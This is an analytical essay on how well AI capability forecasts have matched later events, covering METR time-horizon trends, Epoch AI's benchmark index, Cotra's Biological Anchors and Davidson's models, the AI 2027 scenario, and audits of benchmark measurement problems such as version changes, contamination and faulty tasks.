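| Published | Models included | Doubling time | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 7 hours |
| March 2025 | 2024 only | 104 days | 58 hours |
| January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 9 hours |
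| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 25 hours |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 115 hours |

The 131-day figure comes closest, but it was not available in March 2025. METR calculated it in January 2026, partly from models released during the 20 months in question, and changing the set of tasks alone had shortened the estimate from 165 days. A fairer test of the 131-day trend starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025 and had a horizon of 5.3 hours. A year of 131-day doublings gives about 37 hours, so the trend now looks somewhat too fast, but the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was 2.8 to 12 hours, which gives a range of 20 to 84 hours after a year.

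All these comparisons are rough because METR changed its tasks again in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR had warned in May that its older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The published figures also don't fully agree, since doubling every 3.6 months from one hour in March 2025 would have given 47 hours, not 27. But the seven-month doubling trend would have been right only if the new tasks overstated horizons almost fourfold.

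### What forecasters could have known in March 2025

The faster trend was already in the March 2025 paper. METR had first measured only models from 2023 and 2024 and found that horizons doubled about every six months. When it used only the 2024 models, the doubling time was about three months. Kwa and colleagues concluded that an extrapolation from so little data "would not be robust", and built a set of very short tasks so they could measure older models, back to GPT-2 in 2019.

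Statistically, that was a sensible response. If the points are evenly spaced in time and scatter equally around the line, the uncertainty in the slope is proportional to

1 / (T√n)

where T is the length of the period and n is the number of models. Six models over one year therefore give a slope about nine times as uncertain as 13 models over six years. The longer series has a different weakness, because it averages the old pace with the new one if the pace has changed. Nobody could tell from six models whether it had.

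The paper gave some reasons to take the faster trend seriously. The newest models remained above the long-run line when METR changed its scoring method. Companies had also begun using reinforcement learning to train models to carry out long sequences of actions, which was a plausible cause of the faster growth. Kwa and colleagues thought this training was more likely to speed up growth than to slow it down, but noted that it could be a one-off gain. Their separate forecast from the recent trend gave about a 50% chance that models would reach a one-month horizon in 2027 or early 2028, while their main forecast had a central estimate of late 2029.

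OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. The later conference version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives it a time horizon of about 110 minutes, while extending the seven-month doubling trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives about 70. METR's confidence interval for o3 included 70 minutes, so this one result was not enough to tell whether the trend still held.

A forecaster in March 2025 who gave equal weight to the 212-day and 104-day trends would have predicted a time horizon of about 21 hours for November 2026, with a range of 7 to 58 hours from the two trends. That would have been a good forecast. Averaging is not reliable in general, since Todd did much the same with benchmark scores and predicted progress that was too slow. Even so, forecasters could have given a range that included both trends without any new data. The uncertainty about the pace was a real technical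 difficulty, but quoting only the seven-month figure was a mistake that anyone who had read the paper could have avoided.

### Combining many benchmarks

Time horizons come from a single organisation's tasks. Another way to get a long series is to combine many short-lived benchmarks into one index. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if each shares some tests with other models. Ho and colleagues, whose S-curves come from this method, fitted 1,324 scores with the formula

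score = 1 / [1 + e^(−α(C − D))]

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Rearranging the formula shows that the log-odds of a score equal α(C − D). If capability grows steadily, so do the log-odds of every benchmark's score, which is the reason for using the log-odds scale. Scores depend on C and D only through their difference, so the team fixed the zero point by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of zero.

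On this index GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about half the gap between those two. The formula does not use release dates, so the fitting method did not impose the steady growth. The index also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the single benchmarks that had enough data to test.

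Ho and colleagues tested how well the index forecasts progress by extending its trend as of September 2024. They deliberately chose the worst time for the method, because the first reasoning models were just arriving and every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. The predictions were only slightly too low over the following year. This was a single test, but many human forecasters made much larger errors about reasoning models.

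The error may be small partly because progress had already sped up before September 2024. When Ho and colleagues fitted two joined lines instead of one, the best fit had a bend in April 2024, where the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. They then tested the method on artificial data. It usually detected a real doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported one in 38% of the cases where the pace had not changed, so a bend found this way is a reason to look for other evidence.

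### How strong the evidence for faster progress is

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated. This is a stricter test than checking which curve best fits all the data, because a flexible curve can closely fit past noise and still predict badly.

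Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: Epoch AI's combined index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the current rate of progress. The test doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen the acceleration, since forecasters could not fit a line to reasoning models before any existed.

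The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on WeirdML's conditions, which give models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. Or there may have been too little data to detect a change, since the series had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The three measures that did show a speed-up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The faster trend is therefore well supported for those subjects and less certain for others.

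A more recent dispute shows how much an estimated trend can depend on a few models. In November 2026 METR studied progress inside Anthropic, using the company's own version of Epoch AI's index. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes METR's estimate that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi points out that the public models alone could also fit a single jump in scores with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth at the old rate, but Zvi thinks the unreleased models rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws the graph with different models and finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also matches the data well.

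A single jump leaves future growth as it was, while a steeper slope widens the gap every year, so forecasts depend on which one occurred. Outsiders could not determine this from public scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That risk is real, but the removal means that part of the uncertainty outside the company comes from confidentiality rather than from difficulty in measuring.

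### How far to trust a trend

The strongest argument for extrapolation is its record against human judgement, since the median forecast in FRI's 2022 tournament did not beat a simple trend rule. The time-horizon trend has also passed a test on older data. METR fitted a line to models from 2023 onwards, using only the longer tasks, and found a doubling time of 191 days. When METR extended the line backwards, it agreed well with the results for GPT-2 and GPT-3, which METR measured later on the short tasks. A trend that appears only because researchers picked convenient points would be unlikely to fit models from four years earlier.

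Trends can also hold despite large measurement errors. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox advises policymakers to watch the slope of the line more than the latest point. Figures from Kwa and colleagues support this. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, and on the old trend a one-month horizon, counted as 167 working hours, was 4.8 years away. If o1's true horizon had been half as long, the date would have been only 0.6 years later. If the doubling time had been twice as long, the date would have been 4.8 years later. However, forecasters got the slope wrong after March 2025.

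The newest part of the line matters most for detecting a change, but it is also the least reliable. In January 2026 METR had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. More tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The unreliability is therefore partly a technical problem and partly a funding problem.

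Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which each degree is the same size. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better, so claims about AI "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" have no firm basis. The time horizon illustrates the problem. A system that could do every task an expert can, however long, would have an infinite horizon. If such a system is ever built, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential, even if the technology itself changes gradually.

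The objection is stronger against claims about capability in general than against forecasts of a particular measure. "The best time horizon will exceed 20 hours by November 2026" is true or false whatever the scale. Forecasters can also test which scale better predicts later data, as Epoch AI did. METR chose an exponential because it fitted the horizons from 2019 to 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. METR rejects an S-curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and small differences in the early data would lead to very different ceilings. Those are good reasons for now, but they can't show how long the exponential will last.

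The hardest problem is a change in what drives progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argued that the fast trend came from companies rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, and that this could probably not continue for much more than another year. It forecast that growth would most likely slow in 2026 or 2027, with a possible return to seven-month doublings. One commenter saw early signs of a slowdown in the 80% horizons, which had grown more slowly after o3 than the 50% ones. METR's November 2026 estimated doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown, although the forecast also covers 2027.

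In 2025, Kwa and colleagues noted that limits on computing power could slow the growth of time horizons, while AI systems that do AI research could speed it up, probably once horizons reached tens of hours. The best public models have now reached that length. A straight-line forecast doesn't account for either effect, so forecasters who want to include them have to model the causes of progress as well as its past pace.

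## Timeline models and scenarios checked against events

A timeline model combines several trends, such as spending, chip prices and research progress, to estimate when AI will reach some general threshold. Nobody can score most of these estimates yet, because AI has not reached the thresholds. But the models rest on assumptions about quantities that researchers have since measured, so those assumptions can already be checked.

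### How Biological Anchors works

The most influential early model was Biological Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. It estimates when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Scott Alexander's 2022 summary on Astral Codex Ten, *Biological Anchors*, sets out the steps.

The model starts with the human brain's computing power, which an earlier Open Philanthropy report estimated as the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Cotra took 10¹⁵ as a central value and multiplied it by ten because she judged AI designs less efficient than evolved ones.

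Training such a system takes far more compute than running it. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calculates the amount as

training compute = F × H × KP^α

Here F is the number of operations per second, H is the horizon length, and KP^α is the number of rounds of feedback that a model with P parameters needs, where K and α are constants. The horizon length is how much experience the model needs for each round of feedback on its performance. That might be a second for guessing the next word, but years for running a company. A comment on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* puts the original report's median number of rounds at 22 trillion. With F at 10¹⁶, a horizon of 100 seconds then requires about 2 × 10³¹ operations, and a horizon of three years about 2 × 10³⁷. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

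She also tried three other comparisons, and gave each one a weight. The table shows Astral Codex Ten's rounded figures.

| Basis of the estimate | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Everything a brain computes from birth to adulthood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
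| Everything animals' nervous systems have computed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| Network with about as many parameters as the human genome could encode | 10³³ | 10% |

Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the remaining 10% covers the possibility that all these figures are much too low.

Finally, Cotra projected how much compute developers could afford. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations. She assumed the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, and that the amount needed would halve every two to three years as methods improved. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of GDP. The model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

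### How a growth rate moves the date by decades

A much simpler version gives nearly the same answer. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to rise from C to the required amount R is

years = log₁₀(R/C) / log₁₀(g)

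GPT-3, the largest language model in 2020, took roughly 10²³ operations to train. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* gives Cotra's median requirement as 10³⁵, which is 10¹² times as many. Her assumptions imply that each year prices improve by a factor of 1.32, methods improve by about 1.32 and spending grows by 1.41, for a combined factor of about 2.5 a year.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Date |
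|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 2.5× | 2050 |
| Methods improve 3× a year, other rates unchanged | 5.6× | 2036 |
| All rates as later measured | 12× | 2031 |

At Cotra's growth rates, making the compute requirement a hundred times smaller brings the date forward by only five years, to 2045. Critics argued mostly about the strange-looking estimates of that requirement, but the growth rates had more effect on the date.

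### What researchers have measured since

The measurements in the next table mostly come from Epoch AI, as John Crox reports them in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025).

| Input | Cotra's assumption | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compute required | Median 10³⁵, with estimates from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ | Still unknown, but 10²⁴ was too low, since GPT-4 took about 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, then 1.4× a year | About $400 million for GPT-4.5 in early 2025, after growth of about 2.5× a year |
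| Operations per dollar | 1.3× a year | 1.35× to 1.6× a year |
| Efficiency of methods | 1.3× a year | About 3× a year |
| Effective compute | About 2.5× a year | About 12× a year |

In 2022 Alexander thought that a billion-dollar training run by 2025 was starting to sound absurd, but Cotra's figure was within a factor of three. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that she was right about the role of compute and about most of the inputs, and that her date was some twenty years too late mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. (The post gives her assumed growth in effective compute as 3.6 times a year, which seems to be a slip, since her own rates multiply to about 2.5.)

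### Which errors someone could have caught in 2020

Cotra said she had studied algorithmic progress less than any other input. She relied mainly on one paper, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She then lengthened the halving time because she expected researchers to make slower progress on general ability than on a narrow task with a clear benchmark.

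The adjustment went in the wrong direction, though the argument for it was plausible. A halving time of 16 months moves the simple calculation from 2050 to 2044, so the adjustment accounts for about six of the 19 years between 2031 and 2050. A reviewer might have recovered a few more of those years. Another comment on Cotra's 2022 update points out that the same paper had found faster progress for some reinforcement-learning systems and for some transformers, the design behind modern language models.

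Most of the error would have remained. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that Cotra had little freedom to choose a much faster rate of algorithmic progress, because no better study existed. Another participant suspects that social pressure shaped the answer, and that Cotra would have adjusted some other input if a faster rate had produced an uncomfortably early date. Cotra (2022) later moved her median from 2050 to 2040, and the participant notes that she did so through several changes, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. The revision shows that a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date in 2020, but it isn't evidence of why Cotra preferred the later one.

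Cotra predicted poorly where the error would be. Hadshar quotes her opinion that the hardware price forecasts were "the most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she had neither read the semiconductor industry's reports nor interviewed its experts, but those forecasts turned out to be nearly right.

Cotra's most avoidable mistake was using single values for the rates at which prices and methods would improve, even though she used wide ranges for the compute required. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher at Apollo Research, later criticised this as overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect. She could have varied each rate separately, without new data, to see how strongly the date depended on it.

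Changing several inputs at once can hide how much a forecast depends on each one. When Alexander ran the model with his own assumptions in 2022, he used a faster halving time of 18 months for algorithmic progress, but also lower spending, slower economic growth and a slower fall in chip prices. These changes partly offset each other, so the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065.

### Davidson's revision and its report card

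In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model that added feedback to Cotra's framework. In the model, as AI automates more tasks, it attracts more investment and speeds up research on chips and methods. Davidson estimated that AI able to do every economic task would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. With its original settings, the model predicted full automation in about 2040.

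Davidson's settings implied that methods would improve by only about a quarter each year, even more slowly than Cotra assumed. Yet a commenter on Cotra's 2022 update had already mentioned newer estimates that efficiency was doubling every year.

Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's model, and the date moved from 2040 to late 2034. He also estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, so they were further along than Davidson had assumed. That reduced the total requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². The two changes together moved the date to late 2028. The mean of Crox's three scenarios was 2030.

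Measured numbers account for only about half of the model's shift to 2030, although Astral Codex Ten presents that date as the result of correcting the model with them. Crox calls the other change "more debatable". Nobody had measured what share of research tasks AI could automate, and Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable. His most aggressive scenario, in which AI can do every task by the end of 2026, now looks wrong.

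### How AI 2027 got its dates

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. The AI Futures Project, a research group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025, and Scott Alexander wrote much of the text. The group also published a model that forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

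*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, explains the calculation. One of the model's two methods extends METR's time horizons. It starts from tasks of 15 minutes at 80% success, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to steady doubling and another 40% to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the faster curve, the time needed for n doublings is

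4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

The forecasters disagreed about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder would need. One chose 1.5 months of work, and Eli Lifland chose ten years. At 167 working hours a month, these thresholds are about 10 and 16 doublings away.

| Threshold | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |

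The model then shortens these times to account for AI speeding up AI research. On the faster curve, an 80-fold disagreement about the threshold changes the date by only eight months, so the forecast date depends mostly on the choice of curve.

Titotal objects mainly to that curve. Its doublings can never take more than 45 months in total, however many there are, so the time horizon becomes infinite at that point. The starting point has little effect on the forecast. When a Reddit user replaced the initial 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, the model still gave a median date of 2035. The forecasters had also treated the 10% reduction as certain, and some of the code did not match the written description.

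An infinite horizon isn't absurd in principle, but that doesn't show when AI would reach one. The forecasters' arguments for this particular curve were weak. For example, they noted that companies now release models sooner after training. Titotal replied that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

Lifland had checked the critique for factual errors before publication, and he revised the model to include uncertainty about the 10% figure. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts many of the criticisms but argues that a flawed model can still be useful. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

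Early results could not settle the dispute because the two curves start out almost the same. After one year, steady doubling gives a horizon of 1.6 hours and the faster curve gives 1.9, but after three years they give 64 hours and about 10,000 hours. A forecaster could therefore match the first year of data closely and still be badly wrong about the date.

### The most likely year and the median year

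AI 2027 describes a modal scenario, meaning a course of events its authors considered especially likely. None of them had 2027 as their median date for superintelligence, the date by which they thought it had a 50% chance of having arrived.

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% over later years. The most likely single year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50%. The forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will not arrive in 2027. Forecasts of AI timelines usually have this shape, since AI can arrive only a few years sooner than expected but may arrive decades later.

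A whole scenario is even less likely to come true, because every detail has to be right. Kokotajlo accepts this in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He values scenarios as a complement to probability forecasts, because writing out each step can show that a future is more or less plausible than it first seemed.

Readers easily confuse the year in which a scenario is set with the year its authors forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* carried the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Observer (2026) reported that the authors had pushed the likely arrival of human-level AI back to between 2029 and 2032, but it compared their new estimates with the scenario's year rather than their earlier ones, which exaggerates how much their forecast had changed.

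### How AI 2027 has fared

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the pace of real progress with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. A score of 100% means that progress matched the scenario's pace, and 50% means that it was half as fast. The overall score for quantitative progress was about 65%, which a preliminary update in July raised to about 75%.

| Measure | Scenario or model | Outcome |
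|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Central path of the April 2025 model | 104% of the predicted pace |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Curve on the published graph | 66% of the predicted pace |

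The last two rows differ because the published graph contained an error, which anyone could have found by comparing the graph with the model's output.

The overall figure depends on how the grader combines the results. Lifland and Kokotajlo got between 58% and 66% by grouping the predictions into categories. Scoring the predictions individually instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They were grading their own work, but an outside count was similarly mixed. In April 2026 the *AI 2027 Tracker* rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, and four as behind. The rest were only starting to emerge or could not be tested yet.

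AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred, while most surveys and expert panels predicted slower progress. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so they moved this period to mid-2028 through mid-2030. At the time, Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

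According to the tracker, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws on its own, about a year before a comparable system does so in the scenario. The scenario's political predictions had mixed results. It has people sympathetic to AI safety losing influence in May 2027, which FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compares with President Trump's earlier order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's models. The scenario also predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, but this did not happen.

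### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He described text predictors becoming chatbots, then systems that write notes to themselves before answering, then groups of agents that check each other's work. He also predicted training runs costing more than $100 million by 2023 and an "age of the AI assistant" in 2026. All of this happened roughly when he predicted. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had kept asking what the obvious next use of the technology would be, and had extrapolated the growth in model size that Cotra had studied. He thinks he was lucky with the exact years.

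*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of the scenario's claims about 2022 to 2024. By its yearly counts, 19 were completely correct, nine were partly correct or ambiguous, and seven were wrong. The share of completely correct claims fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. The evaluator spent only about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition.

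Kokotajlo's political claims did worse than his technical ones. He expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate systems for different ideological groups. In 2021 he saw technology companies using their moderation rules to favour the left, and he assumed they would continue and their opponents would build alternatives. Instead, many companies stopped, and some changed sides. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that steady trends help people forecast AI capabilities but not politics. Kokotajlo did extend a political trend, but it reversed within a few years.

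He made technical mistakes too. He thought developers would train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they mainly used mathematics, coding and web research. He also expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did. People remember this scenario partly because it did well, so a fair test of the method would also grade the forgotten scenarios from 2021.

### Right structure, wrong parameters

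The verdict that Cotra had the right structure calls for some caution, because almost any kind of progress fits the framework. Any software improvement that raises performance can count as a gain in effective compute. In February 2026, a year after GPT-4.5's release, Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had yet done a substantially larger training run than that model's. Capabilities had still risen quickly. Supporters of the framework can attribute the rise to better methods, but predicting it would have required forecasting those methods. Transformative AI has also not arrived, so the corrected date of about 2030 matches current opinion but has not been tested.

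Even so, the evidence points to a specific technical difficulty. Cotra had a theory of how compute leads to capability but lacked a good measurement of one growth rate. Using the best-known figure of the time unadjusted would still have left about 13 of the 19 years of error in the simple calculation. That supports technical immaturity as an explanation, but of a kind that research can reduce. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of the halving time, all between six and eight months.

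Institutional weakness explains why the error lasted. Cotra had said plainly which input she had researched least, yet Davidson used an even slower rate three years later, after faster estimates had appeared. Few outsiders were responsible for checking. AI 2027 shows the benefit of making a model easy to check. It published its code in April 2025, and by June a physicist working in his spare time had found the flaws in the curve.

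## Audits of benchmarks and comparisons with real work

Most of the forecasts examined so far predicted benchmark scores or time horizons, and researchers judged them against figures that evaluators later published. Those figures contain errors, which can make a good forecast look bad. Even accurate figures can mislead people about how much real work AI will do.

### What goes into a score

A benchmark score depends on the benchmark version, the prompts and tools, the computing budget and the grader as well as the model, so forecasting a score also means forecasting these choices.

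The software used to run models can change which one ranks first on a benchmark. In November 2026 researchers published ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday jobs involving email, calendars and bills. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 when both ran in a program called Pi, but lost to it in Claude Code. One of Meta's models scored 56% in Pi and 38% in Claude Code. The question "Whose model will lead ShellBench next year?" therefore has no single answer unless the rule for settling it names the program.

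METR saw a smaller effect when it switched to new agent software in January 2026. It ran five models on the same tasks with the old and new software. It measured a time horizon for OpenAI's o3 of 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in each figure, but o3 and GPT-4o both succeeded significantly more often with the old software.

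The computing budget and the grader also affect scores. Costa cites research in which fixed budgets understated some models' performance or changed how models ranked, and a study in which the same answers received different scores when a different AI model graded them. METR has found that AI agents do much worse when graders assess the whole piece of work than when a program checks it automatically. A forecaster can specify all these settings in the resolution rule, but evaluators may have stopped using them by the resolution date.

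### A public record with few usable points

Costa tried to forecast AI milestones from public data and found that the data could not support the forecast. Costa planned to work out how capability grows with training compute, which requires models with both a compute estimate and a capability measurement. The dataset covered 62 models up to 12 August 2026, some closed and some open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

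| | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 27 | 35 |
| With an estimate of training compute | 8 | 35 |
| With a METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| With both | 7 | 0 |

Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed models, including every closed model in the sample from 2026. Forecasters can't treat these gaps as random, because the models without estimates are the newest and most capable. The seven models with both figures come from a narrow period, and a line fitted to them can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of training methods, which were improving at the same time.

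Part of the gap comes from the audit's design, because Costa used only time horizons measured on the newer version of METR's tasks. METR had published horizons for several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, using an older version. METR also says that it lacks the capacity to test every notable model, so the horizons are missing partly because of limited funding and staff. Compute figures are missing mostly because developers have not disclosed them.

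Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative observations in the record (73%) came from METR's time-horizon work. If METR's tasks suit AI unusually well, all 52 will be too high. By a standard measure of concentration, the record is equivalent to one with only 1.85 equally represented sources.

The 73% figure calls for some caution. Costa is the sole author, chose the models partly because they had the records needed for the original forecast, and warns that the percentages describe this sample and not the whole field. The 52 observations also seem to count each of the 26 models twice, once at 50% success and once at 80%. Counting each model once would lower METR's share to 58%. Even so, few other organisations have measured the same models in the same way for long enough to check METR's results.

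### What happens when a benchmark changes version

Forecasters who want a long series of results often have to join two versions of a test. METR's January 2026 revision of its tasks shows what can go wrong, because METR measured some models on both versions.

| Model | Horizon with old tasks (minutes) | Horizon with new tasks (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
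| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

The older model's horizon fell and the newer models' horizons rose. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times GPT-4's on the old tasks and 91 times GPT-4's on the new ones. Both comparisons used the same models, so the larger ratio does not reflect a change in the AI. METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and chance variation between runs, and a small part to the new agent software.

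Costa summarised the change by fitting a line to seven models that METR had measured with both versions:

log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon)

If the slope b were 1, switching to the new tasks would multiply every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. Costa found a slope of 1.206, so a horizon that doubles on the old tasks grows 2.3-fold on the new ones, and one that grows eightfold on the old tasks grows 12-fold on the new ones. A correct forecast of eightfold growth on the old tasks would therefore look about a third too low when checked against the new ones.

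The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the eightfold increase could correspond to an increase of about eightfold to 18-fold. The estimate also depends on the version of the data, since the same calculation with the figures METR published in January gives a slope of about 1.26. Costa used the figures available in August, after METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, and that correction may explain the difference.

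Seven models are too few to measure the slope well. The slope's standard error is about 0.07, and with seven models researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 1, at the usual 5% significance level, only if the true difference is at least 3.5 standard errors, or about 0.25. With a larger sample, about 2.9 standard errors is enough, so detecting a difference of 0.10 requires a standard error of about 0.034, a little under half the present one. Halving the standard error takes four times as many models, because it shrinks with the square root of their number. Costa's full calculation gives 31 models.

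Researchers could manage with fewer models if they chose ones that ranged widely in ability. But METR re-tested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the older ones. Companies could reduce this seemingly technical uncertainty by keeping old models available to evaluators.

Linking scores from two different tests is harder still. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MMLU-Pro, its harder successor. The slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores was 0.98 on the log-odds scale, 1.31 in plain percentages and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. Whether MMLU-Pro appears to stretch the differences between models therefore depends on the scale the forecaster chooses.

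### Saturated, leaked and faulty questions

A benchmark becomes less informative over time, even if it is never revised. The most common reason is saturation, when scores get so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish between models. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

MMLU scores took longer to level off. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Lee notes that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't seen the answer key can't score much above 93%. Frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and companies have stopped reporting the results. Someone who predicted in 2024 that gains on MMLU would slow was right, but AI was still improving quickly on harder tests.

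Time horizons have no such ceiling, but they become very imprecise once a model can complete most of the longest tasks. METR first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. Joel Becker, a METR researcher, told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate to eight or 20 hours.

A second problem is contamination. If benchmark questions get into a model's training data, the model may recall the answers without being able to work them out. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes a 2024 audit of 255 studies that had tested ChatGPT. In one year, the researchers running those studies exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models. Exposure doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the questions, or that scores rose as a result. But when contamination does raise scores, forecasts of those scores look too low, and people who rely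 on the scores expect too much of the model.

Faulty tasks can raise or lower scores. In its January 2026 revision, METR removed 15 of its 170 original tasks and changed another 53, or 40% in total. Some tasks had confusing descriptions, which could make a capable model fail. Others let a model get credit without doing the work, and some had errors in their scoring programs. For 26 tasks, METR changed its estimate of how long the task takes a person, which changes a model's time horizon even if its performance stays the same.

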